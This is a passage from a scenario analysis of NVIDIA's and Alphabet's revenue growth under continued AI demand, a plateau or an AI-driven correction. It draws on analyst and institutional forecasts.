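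Over two years, analysts' expectations are closer to NVIDIA's. Yicai's *华尔街密集调降目标价* (2026) (roughly, "Wall Street slashes its price targets") cites forecasts from the data company LSEG that revenue will double over the two years after fiscal 2027, which is 41% a year if growth is steady. But if revenue grew 75% in fiscal 2028, it would need to grow only 14% in fiscal 2029 to match those forecasts, about half of what carry-over alone would provide. The LSEG figures date from before NVIDIA raised its forecast, so analysts may since have raised theirs.

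Evercore's Mark Lipacis was more optimistic about earnings, even though he downgraded the shares in November. Yicai reports that he cut his price target from $465 to $186 but still expected earnings of $23.27 a share in 2028. The lower target came from what he thought investors would pay for each dollar of earnings. In the October quarter, NVIDIA earned $2.68 a share on revenue of $115.8 billion. At that ratio, his 2028 estimate would require revenue of about $1 trillion. If he meant the calendar year, this is close to the $1.05 trillion in the "plans met" scenario for fiscal 2029.

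### Scenarios for an AI correction

Economists who model an AI crash usually estimate the damage to GDP and share prices, so their results are hard to compare with a company's sales. The International Monetary Fund's latest *World Economic Outlook* puts the loss to American GDP at about 2%, nearly the same as Perkins's estimate, according to 董.

Even a change of 2% of GDP could accompany a severe loss of revenue for NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's data-centre revenue returned to its 2023 level along with technology investment, it would fall 88%, from about $393 billion this fiscal year to $47.5 billion, compared with 36% in the cut above.

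That probably reads Perkins too literally, because AI chips are likely to take a larger share of technology investment than they did in 2023, even after a crash. An 88% fall would also require the world to nearly stop adding compute. If it happened in 2027, the installed base would grow only about 7% by the accelerator formula. Past slumps in equipment sales give little reason to expect a fall that large within a year or two, although none followed growth this fast.

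With Perkins's timing, revenue would fall less in the first year. If NVIDIA met its forecast and data-centre sales then fell 36% in early 2028, fiscal 2029 revenue would be only about 13% lower than fiscal 2028's, compared with 20% if the same cut came a year earlier. Sales would have risen so much by the end of fiscal 2028 that much of the fall would only bring them back towards that year's average.

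The ECB warns that markets are vulnerable to disappointing news about the "rate and form of AI adoption", which could reduce expected earnings. This could happen in any of the slower scenarios, even the one in which NVIDIA still grows 28%, because that would be far below what NVIDIA has told investors to expect. The resulting fall in share prices could make it harder for AI companies to raise money, which could then turn slower growth into a cut.

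### The assumptions that matter most

NVIDIA's projected growth depends most on how quickly its data-centre sales change each quarter. If those sales grew 5% a quarter instead of staying flat, NVIDIA's fiscal 2028 growth would be 28% rather than 14%. If they fell 5% a quarter, it would be 1%. Faster growth in its other businesses, at 42% instead of 10%, would add only about two points.

Competition could affect NVIDIA's growth nearly as much as the pace of the market. Analysts quoted by Yicai expected customers to order more from AMD, NVIDIA's closest rival in GPUs, to reduce their dependence on NVIDIA. If customers moved a tenth of their planned NVIDIA purchases to AMD, TPUs or other chips, NVIDIA's growth in the plateau would drop from 14% to about 3%. The effect would be much smaller while NVIDIA still had other customers waiting.

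Alphabet's total growth depends more on Cloud than on Services, even though Services is three times as large. Across the four scenarios, Cloud's growth ranges from -20% to 60%, which changes Alphabet's total growth by about 19 percentage points. Services' growth ranges only from 5% to 11%, which changes the total by less than five points.

In a recession, Services would matter more than Cloud to Alphabet's growth. If Services revenue shrank by 5% instead of growing by 5%, Alphabet's growth would be 7.5 percentage points lower, a bigger loss than a 30% fall in Cloud would cause. Jason Wu of the IMF told Yicai that hyperscalers are counting on AI to raise income from businesses such as advertising, but that those gains may not last. If they faded during an ordinary advertising slump, the 5% Services growth assumed in the cut scenario would be too high.
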